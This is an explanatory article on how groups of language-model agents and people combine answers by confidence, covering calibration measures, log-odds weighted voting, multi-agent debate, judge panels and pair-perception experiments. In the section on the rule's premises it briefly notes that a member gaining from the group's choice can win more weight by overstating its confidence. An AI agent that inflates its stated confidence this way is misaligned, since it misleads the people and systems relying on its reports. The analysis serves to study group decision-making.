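# When confident but wrong AI agents win group decisions, and what calibration must guarantee

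## Confidence, calibration and the ways a group reaches an answer

When a group of people or AI systems has to settle on one answer, it often gives the most weight to whoever sounds surest. Whether this helps or hurts depends on whether the surer members are right more often. Psychologists have studied the effect in small human groups such as panels and committees. AI researchers now face it too, because language models (programs that answer questions in text) increasingly work in groups.

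In a hypothetical case, someone asks three AI agents which planet has the shortest day. Two answer Jupiter, which is correct, with 60% and 65% confidence. The third answers Mercury with 95% confidence. A majority vote gives Jupiter. A group that follows its most confident member gives Mercury, and so does a group that weights each vote by the log odds of its stated confidence, because the 95% vote outweighs the other two combined. If the agents discuss the question first, the two that were right may switch to Mercury.

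A lone wrong agent does sometimes win a real discussion. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports experiments in which one agent in a group was misinformed. Discussion never did significantly better than a majority vote among agents with matching exposure to the misinformation, and on a set of ethics questions it scored 0.07 to 0.12 lower for all three models. The misinformed agent harmed the results by dissenting more often and through its place in the conversation. Confidence was not obviously the cause, since agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent adopted its answer no more often than any other dissenter's.

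### What a confidence report can get right or wrong

An agent's confidence is the probability it states that its own answer is correct. An agent is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a share p are correct. For example, eight in ten of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Discrimination is a separate property that measures how well an agent's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. Bang and Frith (2017) call this resolution in *Making better decisions in groups*, a review of the human research.

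Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, use an agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence to show that calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of any single one. The agent is perfectly calibrated, but it reports the same confidence whether it is right or wrong, so nobody can use that confidence to decide which answers to drop. Other members of a group would learn how far to trust the agent overall, but not when to trust it.

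Calibration also depends on how hard the questions are. Bang and Frith report that people tend to be overconfident on hard problems and underconfident on easy ones, so the same person can appear better or worse calibrated depending on the test.

Researchers usually put numbers on these properties with three measures. For the Brier score, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, square the result, and average over all answers. Lower is better. For expected calibration error (ECE), sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin, take the gap between average confidence and the share correct, then average the gaps, giving each bin weight according to how many answers it holds:

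ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

AUROC measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence does not separate the two.

Here are four invented agents. Each answers 100 questions and gets 70 right.

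| Agent | Confidence it states | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all 100 (70 right) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| B | 95% on all 100 (70 right) | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| C | 90% on 60 (54 right), 40% on 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| D | 99% on 60 (54 right), 80% on 40 (16 right) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.79 |

For agent A, each correct answer adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 to the Brier total and each wrong one adds 0.7² = 0.49, so the average is 0.21. For agent D, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.40, or about 0.21.

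Agents A and C both have an ECE of zero, although only C's confidence is useful for sorting answers. Any agent can reach zero by stating its overall accuracy on every question. The Brier score does distinguish A from C, but it combines calibration and discrimination in one number. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, describe how it splits into a penalty for miscalibration, a credit for discrimination, and a term that depends only on how often the agent is right. For agent D the sum is 0.07 − 0.06 + 0.21, so the penalty slightly exceeds the credit and D scores slightly worse than A. Yet D is easier to repair, because anyone with a record of its past answers can read its 99% as 90% and its 80% as 40%, which turns it into agent C, while no relabelling helps A.

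Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking measures such as AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration. That seems hasty for groups, because an agent that reports the same confidence on every question doesn't help the others judge which of its answers to trust, even if it is calibrated. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) treats a confidence signal as useful when it is calibrated and also ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

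ECE also depends on the number and width of the bins, and Lin and colleagues note that this choice can change which of two methods looks better. Large calibration errors show up however the bins are chosen. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), a program combined the answers of several language models and computed a probability for the winning answer. That probability averaged 0.991, but the winning answer was right only 76.9% of the time. The ECE was 0.223, almost exactly the gap between average probability and accuracy. The combined answers still beat the best single model by 2.0 points, so a group can choose well while being badly overconfident.

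### Comparing one agent's confidence with another's

Calibration and discrimination describe one agent at a time. A group also has to weigh one agent's stated confidence against another's. This requires comparability, which means that the same stated confidence corresponds to the same chance of being right for every agent.

Suppose agents B and C are in a group that always takes its most confident member's answer. B reports 95% confidence every time and C never reports more than 90%, so the group gives B's answer to all 100 questions and scores 70%. Suppose agent A then replaces B. A is right exactly as often and differs from B only in reporting 70% confidence. The group now takes C's answer on the 60 questions where C reports 90%, and A's answer on the other 40. If A is right as often on those 40 as it is elsewhere, the group gets 54 + 28 = 82 right, well above either member alone.

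Perfect calibration on a shared set of questions makes agents' confidence comparable across that set. Two agents that overstate their chances by the same amount are also comparable, though neither is calibrated. People's confidence is often not comparable. Bang and Frith point out that how confidently someone speaks varies with personality, gender and culture, which makes misreadings more likely in diverse groups.

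Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, tested the surest-answer approach on models that answer questions about images, using 34 confidence measures, 24 combinations of models and 20 datasets. Their method needs each model to recognise its own errors and the models' confidences to be on a common scale. The ensemble often beat its best member without explicit recalibration. But results varied with the dataset, the wording of the prompt and the choice of models, and some ensembles did worse than their best member.

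One model, GLM 4.6V, was especially hard to combine with others, and performance recovered when the confidence measure happened to avoid its answers. That looks like a comparability failure, but the model also caused trouble in an ensemble of only its own repeated runs, which necessarily share the same confidence scale. Poor discrimination may therefore be part of the cause.

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

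The simplest way to get a model's confidence score is to ask the model for it. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model sees the question and its own full response, then gives a score from 0 to 100, which the researchers divide by 100. With other prompts, the model gives its answer and the answer's probability at the same time.

A second source of confidence scores is the probability a language model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but this penalizes long answers, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. That score still depends on the wording as well as the claim, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" can get different scores even though they are the same answer. A variant called P(True) partly avoids this problem by asking the model to mark its proposed answer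 true or false and using the probability it assigns to "true" as its confidence.

Token probabilities also depend on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only that text, using five small open models on four sets of questions. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers changed too, with AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757, compared with 0.702 for the models' stated confidence. In 8 of the 20 pairings of model and question set, the change reversed whether token probability or stated confidence looked better calibrated. Two teams could therefore measure the same model's confidence in the same answer and get numbers that can't be compared.

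The remaining approach is to ask a model the same question many times and count how often the most common answer comes up. Lin and colleagues describe refinements that group the samples by meaning, so that different phrasings of one answer count together. More samples require more computation. Agreement measures how consistently a model answers, so a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer can score high.

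Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model can be well calibrated on one of these signals and poorly calibrated on another. Which signal matters depends on who uses it. A program that counts votes can read token probabilities, if it has access to them, or draw repeated samples. Agents that talk to one another normally see only text, so they rely on stated confidence numbers, which tend to be too high, and on hedges such as "probably".

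### How groups turn several answers into one

In an independent vote, each member answers without seeing the others' answers. A majority vote counts every answer equally, a confidence-weighted vote gives more confident answers more weight, and the highest-confidence rule takes the most confident member's answer on each question. Confidence affects the result only through the counting rule, so whoever runs the vote can correct for a member that overstates its confidence.

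In a discussion, agents see one another's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Papers on AI often call this "multi-agent debate". In a common version, every agent answers alone, reads the others' answers, revises over one or more rounds, and then votes. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, used a freer format in which four agents spoke in random order for four rounds before a majority vote. Confidence can matter even when all votes count equally, because it may already have changed what people or agents vote for.

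In adversarial debate, two agents argue for opposing answers and a judge, human or AI, decides. Researchers propose it mainly as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) explicitly distinguish it from discussion followed by voting. They use a variant in which one model proposes and defends an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. Much depends on the judge. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised accuracy from about 85% to 90% with GPT-5.2 as judge and lowered it from about 85% to 79% with Claude Sonnet 4, although the drop was not statistically significant.

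A panel of models can also check another model's work. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes the move from a single model judge, with its own biases, to a set of lighter models from different developers' families that vote on the verdict. The vote need not be decided by majority. In *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), a committee accepts database code written by another model only if every judge agrees, which suits cases where accepting an error is worse than rejecting good work.

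Adding judges helps less if they have shared errors, meaning that they are wrong on the same questions more often than independent judges would be. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models judge inferences between sentences. The panel was worth only about two independent votes when measured by right and wrong answers, and between 2.3 and 6.5 by measures that also consider which wrong label a judge picked.

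### Better than whom?

Whether a group "beats individuals" depends on whether we compare it with its average member or its best member, the one with the highest accuracy working alone. The best member is the stricter baseline, and it is the right one for someone who already knows which member that is. The average is the right comparison for someone who would otherwise pick a member at random.

Pappu and colleagues tested a team of four older models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Alone, the models scored 73.5%, 59.5%, 37.5% and 33.5%, an average of 51.0%. After discussion the team scored 63.0%, which was 12 points above that average but more than 10 points below its best member. On the paper's other four benchmarks the team came within two points of its best member, a difference too small to mean much with 100 problems each. The larger shortfalls in the paper's headline, from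 6.3% to 41.1%, are measured against a harder standard than the best member's score. That standard is the score a team would get if it picked a correct answer whenever any member had one.

Human groups can fall short of both their average member and their best member. In *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* (Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues, 2014), 146 students ranked 12 items by their value for surviving a plane crash in the Canadian cold, first alone and then in 48 groups of about three. On average, the groups scored 0.21 points below their average member, a negligible gap, and 5.50 points below their best. Part of the second gap is probably luck, since the top scorer of three on a single task will often have done better than they usually would.

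Groups can meet the strict baseline. Bang and Frith cite studies of skin and breast cancer diagnosis in which doctors worked independently and their equally weighted majority vote was more accurate than the single best doctor.

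## The best way to weight votes by confidence, and what it assumes

When all members are equally likely to be right, no rule beats an equally weighted vote like the cancer doctors'. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is the case when someone samples one model repeatedly. But if some members are more accurate than others, or are surer of some answers than of others, a group can do better by weighting their votes unequally. Mathematicians have worked out the best weights for questions with two options.

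### Multiplying the odds

Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A member who is right with probability c has odds of c/(1 − c), so a probability of 80% gives odds of 4 to 1.

Suppose options X and Y start out equally likely. One member votes for X and is right 80% of the time, and another votes for Y and is right 60% of the time. If X is correct, the first member was right and the second was wrong, which has probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If Y is correct, the first was wrong and the second was right, which has probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The odds in favour of X are therefore 0.32 to 0.12, or 2.67 to 1, a probability of 73%. Dividing the first member's odds of being right by the second's gives the same ratio, 4 ÷ 1.5 = 2.67.

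With more members, multiply together the odds of everyone who votes for X and divide by the odds of everyone who votes for Y. If the result is above 1, choose X. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote gets the weight

w = log(c / (1 − c))

and the option with the larger total wins. If the winner leads by D, the group's own confidence should be 1/(1 + e^(−D)), using natural logarithms.

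The weight is 0 at 50% confidence, 0.41 at 60%, 1.39 at 80%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. Raising confidence from 90% to 99% adds more weight than raising it from 50% to 90%. Below 50% the weight is negative, so the vote counts towards the other option.

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, showed that these log-odds weights are optimal when members err independently. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, present the rule as a corollary of Bayes' theorem and credit earlier versions, including a 1961 thesis on making digital systems reliable. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) gives a short proof. For any set of votes, either the members who chose X are right and the rest are wrong, or the reverse. Every decision rule selects one of these two possibilities,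 and the log-odds rule always selects the more likely one. Always following the best member is also a decision rule, so the weighted vote is never less accurate than the best member when the assumptions hold.

A weighted vote can be more accurate than a majority vote. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) gives an example in which two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the two better members alone. The weighted vote lets those two decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't, and it is right 92.7% of the time.

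A member's weight depends only on its own accuracy, but its influence also depends on the other members' weights. Shapley and Grofman also describe a group whose members are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time. The best member's weight exceeds the other two combined, so that member decides every question. If the weakest member's accuracy rises from 55% to 65%, any two members can outvote the third, and the best rule becomes an ordinary majority vote, which is right 71.9% of the time.

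When a question has more than two options and an agent's errors spread evenly over the m wrong answers, its weight becomes log(m × c/(1 − c)), the form that *A Jury, Not an Electorate* uses for language models. On a four-option question, an answer with 40% confidence then gets a positive weight, because guessing would be right only 25% of the time.

### How closely real groups follow the rule

*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the rule with three students judging a criminal case. One is 76% sure that the suspect is innocent, and the other two are each 51% sure of guilt. Under a majority vote, the verdict is guilty. Under log-odds weighting, the first student's vote has a weight of 1.15 and the other two have 0.04 each, so the verdict is innocent, with a group confidence of 75%. If the other two had each been 65% sure,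 their combined weight would have been 1.24 and the weighted verdict would have been guilty.

The researchers then tested whether people in a real discussion weight each other's answers this way. They put 21 students into seven groups of three. In each of 12 rounds, every student watched a rapid sequence of 11 to 13 red and blue disks and judged whether it came from a fair coin or a biased one that gives red 60% of the time. The three students in a group saw different sequences from the same coin, so their evidence was independent. Each gave an answer and a confidence between 50% and 100%. The group then talked, usually for less than two minutes, and gave a joint answer and confidence. A lottery rewarded groups for reporting their joint confidence accurately.

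The task has a computable best answer. For example, a fair coin produces the sequence red, red, blue, red, red with probability 0.031, and the biased coin produces it with probability 0.052, so an ideal observer who saw that sequence would be 62% sure it came from the biased coin. Meyen and colleagues counted a group as correct if it chose the coin that was more likely given all three sequences.

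The groups were correct in 76.2% of rounds. The log-odds rule, applied to the students' individual reports, was also correct in 76.2%, and a majority vote was correct in 66.7%. The gap between the two voting rules is probably wider than in most settings, because the researchers designed half of the rounds so that one confident member should outweigh the other two.

Although the accuracies matched, the groups seem to have weighted their members more equally than the rule does. Meyen and colleagues measured this by raising each weight to a power β. A value of 1 reproduces the log-odds rule, 0 gives a majority vote, and a large value lets the surest member decide alone. The average estimate was 0.67, which is low enough to reverse some decisions. In one type of round, an ideal observer of the first sequence would be 81% sure of the fair coin, while ideal observers of the other two would be 58%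 and 72% sure of the biased coin. The log-odds rule favours the fair coin by 1.45 to 1.27, but with β at 0.67 the biased coin wins by 1.43 to 1.28.

Seven groups is a small sample, and a simpler model with β fixed at 1 explained the data about as well after a penalty for the extra parameter. There is stronger evidence that the groups used confidence at all. When the researchers shuffled the confidence ratings at random, 95% of the estimates of β fell below 0.4.

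### Three premises about the members

The log-odds rule is optimal only if the members meet three conditions, any of which can fail while the other two hold.

- **Calibrated reports.** Each member's stated confidence is calibrated.
- **Independent evidence.** Given the correct answer, one member's being right doesn't change the chance that another is. Radiologists who all read the same X-ray, an example from Meyen and colleagues, don't meet this condition.
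- **Honest reports.** Members state the confidence they actually have. Nitzan and Paroush assume that all members share the same objective; a member that gains when the group picks its answer can get more weight by stating a higher number.

The proof also assumes that the two options are equally likely before anyone votes. Berend and Kontorovich consider this a minor restriction, because the starting odds are easy to estimate from data. The group can add the logarithm of those odds to the total, as if it were one more vote.

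In the proofs, each member has one fixed accuracy, which could come from a track record. A member's reported confidence, which can change from question to question, can replace that number only if the member is calibrated.

The group's gain also depends on discrimination. Suppose three independent agents are each right 70% of the time on two-option questions. If all of them always report 70%, the weighted vote is just a majority vote, and it is right 78.4% of the time. Now suppose each agent is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and reports 90% there, but guesses on the other half and reports 50%. Each agent is still calibrated and still right 70% of the time overall. If each agent's strong half is chosen at random, independently of the others', the weighted vote is right 85.9% of the time, while a majority vote is still right 78.4% of the time.

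### When everyone is overconfident

Miscalibration does not always worsen the decision. If every member's log odds are twice what they should be, all the weights double, so both totals double and the same option wins. In the criminal case, the students would report 91%, 52% and 52% instead of 76%, 51% and 51%. The group would still choose innocent, but with 90% confidence instead of 75%, so anyone who acts on that number will take too much risk.

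In the coin experiment, by contrast, the groups' joint confidence was lower than the rule implied. Meyen and colleagues modelled this by multiplying the final log odds by a factor that averaged 0.53, which can't change which coin a group chooses.

A similar factor appears in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, whose program draws eight samples from each model and treats them as eight separate pieces of evidence. For given estimates of the models' reliability, this multiplies every candidate answer's score by eight. The same answer wins, but the program's probability for it moves closer to certainty. This is probably part of why the program was so overconfident.

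An error shared by all members is certain to leave the winner unchanged only if it multiplies everyone's log odds by the same factor. Adding the same number of percentage points to everyone's confidence can change the winner. For example, two members who are 71% sure should narrowly outvote one who is 85% sure, because their log odds add up to 1.79 against 1.73. If all three overstate their confidence by ten points, they report 81%, 81% and 95%, and the single member wins by 2.94 to 2.90. The reports are still comparable, which is enough to identify the surest member, but a weighted vote adds the members' log odds, so their relative sizes must also be right.

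### When one member is overconfident

Unequal overconfidence can do much more damage. Suppose four agents are independent. Three are each right 80% of the time and report 80% confidence, while the fourth is right 60% of the time but always reports 99%. The first three each have a weight of 1.39, for a total of 4.16. The fourth has a weight of 4.60, so the group always adopts its answer and is right only 60% of the time.

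With a correct weight of 0.41, the fourth agent could never change the result, and the group would be right 89.6% of the time. Each of the three good agents would be right 80% of the time alone. Ignoring confidence and counting votes equally, with a coin toss to settle ties, would also help, making the group right 84.8% of the time. Under the actual weights, the group follows the fourth agent even when the three good agents all disagree with it, although they are right in 97.7% of those cases.

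The damage comes in steps as the fourth agent's stated confidence rises:

| Fourth agent reports | Its weight | When it decides the vote | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (correct) | 0.41 | never | 89.6% |
| 90% | 2.20 | whenever the other three disagree among themselves | 80.0% |
| 99% | 4.60 | always | 60.0% |

The last step comes at a stated confidence of about 98.5%, so a cap on weights can help. The program in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* keeps its estimates of each model's reliability between 2% and 98% so that no weight becomes infinite. In the four-agent group, capping stated confidence at 98% would reduce the fourth agent's weight to 3.89. The other three could then overrule it when they all agreed, and the group would be right 80% of the time.

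An average calibration score can miss this problem. The expected calibration error of the four agents' pooled answers is about 0.10, because three of the agents are perfectly calibrated, but the group is right only 60% of the time. In a second group with the same four accuracies, every agent doubles its log odds, so the good agents report 94% confidence and the weak one 69%. This group's pooled error is higher, about 0.13, but it is right 89.6% of the time. Someone who chose the group with the lower calibration error would pick the less accurate one. The accuracy of a weighted vote depends on how miscalibration differs between members, which a pooled score doesn't measure.

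### Taking weights from a track record

Language models can differ in this way. *MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) compared 18 models on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. Models that were more confident on average tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.69. When one model's program was correct and another's was not, the more confident model was right only 42% of the time.

Armstrong corrects each model's confidence using that model's own record. If a model has recently been right 60% of the time when it reported 90% confidence, the correction multiplies its confidence by about two thirds. With this correction, the weighted vote chose a correct program on 27.9% of tasks, up from 13.9%. Many votes were ties, because two programs counted as the same answer only if their code matched almost exactly. With ties broken at random, the gain was still 12.8 percentage points.

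That system weights votes by raw confidence instead of log odds, so a vote at 99% counts 1.65 times as much as one at 60%, compared with about 11 times under the log-odds rule. This is less efficient when confidence is accurate but safer when it isn't. In the four-agent group, weighting by raw confidence would give 80% instead of 60%.

Another approach is to weight agents by how well they answer questions with known answers. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) score each model by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, which penalises confident errors heavily, and set its weight separately for each subject. In one test, they combined three real models with five artificial experts made confidently wrong about economics. Accuracy on economics questions was 67.4% with an equal average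 of all the stated probabilities, 71.6% with a majority vote, and 88.9% with these weights. However, artificial experts that fail so consistently are easy to detect. In a panel of seven real models, the weights beat a majority vote on the harder of two benchmarks by 87.8% to 84.2%, but the best single model scored 88.0%.

Other researchers ignore stated confidence and compute log-odds weights from each model's measured accuracy, as *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) does. This avoids trusting a model's own report, but a short record can produce an infinite weight. An agent that has answered five out of five questions correctly, for example, has infinite estimated odds. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a milder weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. No weight can then exceed one half, so the group loses much of the benefit of one outstanding member.

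Even with a good record of each member's accuracy, a weighted vote can score lower than the best member. On the 1,560 questions in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, nine small models voting together scored 63.0% with equal votes and 73.0% with log-odds weights based on their measured accuracy. The best single model scored 75.0%. If the models' errors had been independent and their accuracies exactly known, the weighted vote should have scored at least as high as the best model. The paper reports that the models agreed on wrong answers more often than independence predicts.

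The same models did better when the program took eight samples from each and split the model's vote according to how often each answer came up, instead of giving the whole vote to one answer. With weights from measured accuracy, the group's score rose to 76.2%, slightly above the best model. Unlike a fixed weight alone, splitting the vote gives less support to an answer when the model's own samples disagree on it.

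## Pairs who share confidence: when two people beat the better one

The students in the coin experiment saw sequences of similar length, so nobody's evidence was systematically better than anyone else's. In many groups, though, one member is better at the task. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, studied this problem in pairs of people who looked at the same thing and sometimes disagreed about what they saw. Pairs who talked did better than their better member when the partners were about equally good, but most pairs did worse than that member when the partners were very unequal.

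### Two people and a faint target

On each trial, both partners saw two displays, one after the other, for 85 milliseconds each. Each display had six striped patches arranged in a circle. In one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and the partners had to say which display contained this target. They answered separately and then compared answers. If they disagreed, they talked until they settled on a joint answer. Then they learned which answer was correct.

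The contrast difference varied, so some trials were much easier than others. Bahrami and colleagues plotted how often a person chose the second display against the contrast at the target's position in the second display minus the contrast there in the first. The curve rises more steeply for people who see small differences more reliably. Its slope is the person's sensitivity, s, which is inversely proportional to σ, the amount of random noise in that person's perception. A pair's joint answers also produce a curve, so the pair's sensitivity can be compared with each member's.

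### What partners might tell each other

How much a pair can gain depends on what the partners communicate. Bahrami and colleagues compared four models, each with a formula for the highest sensitivity a pair could reach. The last two columns of the table apply these formulas to two invented pairs. In both pairs, the better member has a sensitivity of 1, so any number below 1 means the better member should work alone.

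| What the partners share | Sensitivity of the pair | Weaker partner at 0.6 | Weaker partner at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, with a coin toss when they disagree | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Answers only, but feedback teaches them whom to follow | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answers and confidence | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.13 | 0.92 |
| What each one saw and, separately, how noisy it was | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.17 | 1.04 |

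Bahrami and colleagues proposed the third model. Each person perceives a contrast difference x, which is positive if the second display seemed to have the target and negative if the first did. They communicate the ratio x/σ, the perceived difference measured in units of their own noise. The sign of the ratio is their answer and its size is their confidence. The pair adds the two ratios and goes by the sign of the total, so when the partners disagree, the surer partner's answer wins, as under the highest-confidence rule.

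The formula follows from how the two ratios vary. If the true contrast difference is d, the ratios average d/σ₁ and d/σ₂. Each has a standard deviation of 1, because each person's noise is divided by its own standard deviation, σ. The sum therefore averages d(1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂), with a standard deviation of √2 if the two people's noise is independent. Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives d(1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂)/√2. Since sensitivity is proportional to 1/σ, the pair's sensitivity is (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

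### The 41% limit

According to this formula, two equally good partners reach √2 times their individual sensitivity, a gain of 41%. The gain shrinks as the partners become less equal. The pair beats its better member only if

(s_min + s_max)/√2 > s_max, or s_min/s_max > √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414.

Below that limit, the better member would do better alone. If the better member is right 84% of the time at a given contrast difference, a partner with 60% of the better member's sensitivity is right 73% of the time, and the pair is right 87% of the time. A partner with 30% of the better member's sensitivity is right 62% of the time, and that pair is right 82% of the time.

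The second pair loses accuracy because the partners' ratios are not comparable. At this contrast difference, if the target is equally likely to be in either display, an answer with a ratio of 1 is right 88% of the time when it comes from the better member and 65% of the time when it comes from the weaker one, but the pair treats the two answers as equally reliable. The log-odds guarantee doesn't apply here because it requires calibrated probabilities, which these ratios are not.

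Partners who shared x and σ separately could avoid the loss by giving less weight to the noisier observation. Under this fourth model, the pair never does worse than its better member would alone.

### Testing the models

Bahrami and colleagues began with 15 pairs who saw identical displays. In every pair, the weaker member had more than half the sensitivity of the better one. The pairs were significantly more sensitive than their better members, which neither answers-only model allows. The other two models both fit the results, since they predict nearly the same gain for partners this similar.

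Adolescents show a similar benefit. In *Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence*, 18 pairs in a younger group averaged 1.13 times the sensitivity of their better member, and 16 pairs in an older group averaged 1.25 times. Given how similar the partners were, the confidence-sharing formula predicts averages of 1.20 and 1.24.

To distinguish between the two remaining models, Bahrami and colleagues needed very unequal partners. They tested another 11 pairs, secretly adding visual noise to the displays of neither partner, one partner or both, at random on each trial. Pairs still beat their better member when both or neither had the noise. When only one did, the gain disappeared, and the pairs did much worse than they could have by sharing their observations and noise levels separately.

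Most of the pairs' results with a sensitivity ratio below 0.4 were worse than the better member's. Across all conditions, a straight line summarised the relationship:

pair's sensitivity ÷ better member's = 0.74 + 0.60 × (weaker member's ÷ better member's)

The confidence-sharing formula predicts 0.71 for both numbers. The fitted line reaches the break-even point at a ratio of 0.43, close to the predicted 0.41. But each of the 11 pairs contributed four of the 44 data points, so the points are not independent, and the exact break-even point is less certain than the close match suggests.

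Two more experiments tested whether pairs need to talk and whether they need feedback. In one, 14 pairs could share only their answers. When they disagreed, the computer picked one of them to decide for both, and then both learned the correct answer. These pairs did no better than their better member, even though feedback gave them a record of who was usually right. In the other, 11 pairs could talk but never learned whether they had been right. They still beat their better member, and their results did not differ significantly from the confidence-sharing prediction. With only 11 pairs, though, the test could easily have missed a moderate shortfall from that prediction.

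The evidence that partners share confidence is indirect because it comes from the pairs' accuracy, not from a record of what they told each other. Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that partners might have communicated both what they saw and how reliable it was, then used that information poorly. They consider this unlikely because they never observed a pair communicating the two separately.

*The perceptual and social components of metacognition* offers more direct evidence. Partners bet on their answers and shared those bets before deciding together. Pairs whose bets tracked their accuracy more closely, which is a measure of discrimination, performed better and gained more over their average member. This result is a correlation, and the gain is not measured against the better member.

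### When a partner doesn't know its evidence is worse

The secret noise matters because the confidence-sharing model assumes that people know how noisy their own perception is. Someone who doesn't notice that their display has become noisier will keep judging what they see by the old standard. Noise makes the perceived contrast differences more extreme in both directions, so this person's confidence won't fall and may even rise.

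A calculation shows how much sensitivity a pair could lose when one partner doesn't notice their own noise. Suppose two partners start out equally good, and added noise triples one partner's σ, which cuts that person's sensitivity to a third. If the person notices and divides their observation by the new σ, the formula gives the pair 0.94 times the better member's sensitivity. If the person doesn't notice and divides by the old σ, the pair in effect adds two raw observations. The signal doubles, but the noise grows to √(1² + 3²), or 3.16 times one partner's original noise, so the pair drops to 2/3.16 = 0.63 times the better member's sensitivity. To break even, the pair would then need the worse member to have 58% of the better member's sensitivity, up from 41%.

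The real pairs did better than that. At a ratio of one third, the line fitted to their results gives 0.94, the same as the calculation for a partner who notices the added noise. The participants probably sensed at least part of the noise, although nobody had told them about it. A group member that did not know its evidence had got worse could do much more harm than the partners in this experiment.

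Because the noise moved between partners at random, neither could learn who was less reliable. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, made the less reliable partner much easier to identify. They first tested each partner alone, then gave noise to the weaker one on all 128 trials of the main experiment. After every trial, both partners saw who had been right.

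The 15 pairs who talked still did significantly worse than their better member. Another 15 pairs wore earphones and could not talk. Instead, each partner marked an answer on a line, one to five steps from the centre to show confidence, and both then saw the two marks. These pairs did about as well as their better member, and the difference between the two sets of pairs was significant. Bahrami and colleagues suggest that people who talk may feel obliged to treat each other as equals, or that the weaker partner may want to contribute.

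The rating line was not always better than talking. In a second experiment without added noise, pairs who only talked gained the most. Pairs who only used the line had a smaller gain that fell just short of statistical significance. Pairs who did both beat their better member, but by less than pairs who only talked.

### Treating unequal partners as equals

Bang and Frith describe a wider tendency called equality bias, in which members of small groups give everyone's opinion the same weight regardless of ability. Pairs in Denmark, Iran and China showed it. It persisted even when experimenters told people how far apart their abilities were or paid them for joint accuracy.

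When two people disagree, giving their answers equal weight amounts to a coin toss. If one partner is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, the pair will be right 75% of the time, compared with 90% if it always followed the better partner.

Correcting the bias requires the better partner to listen less and the worse one to listen more. *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making* describes an earlier experiment in which testosterone made both partners favour their own opinions. This reduced the bias in the better partners but increased it in the worse ones, and the benefit of working together fell.

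People also match each other's confidence, so partners' reports become more alike over time in their average and spread. This can help equally able partners, because it removes differences in how they use the scale. For unequal partners, it can hide the difference in ability that their confidence should reveal. If the 90% partner and the 60% partner both drift towards reporting 75%, their reports no longer show whom to follow.

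When people match each other's confidence, they may really become more or less sure, or they may only change what they say. Friedemann, Bang and Yeung, in *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, designed two experiments, with 29 and 59 participants, to distinguish these possibilities. Each participant judged simple images alongside one virtual partner and then another. Both partners were computer-generated and 80% accurate, but one was overconfident and the other underconfident. Participants believed the partners were earlier participants who were about as good as they were.

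On a third of the trials, participants didn't see their partner's response. Instead, they could look at an easier version of the image before making a final choice. Someone who feels unsure should want that second look more often, so Friedemann and colleagues used these choices as a measure of private confidence.

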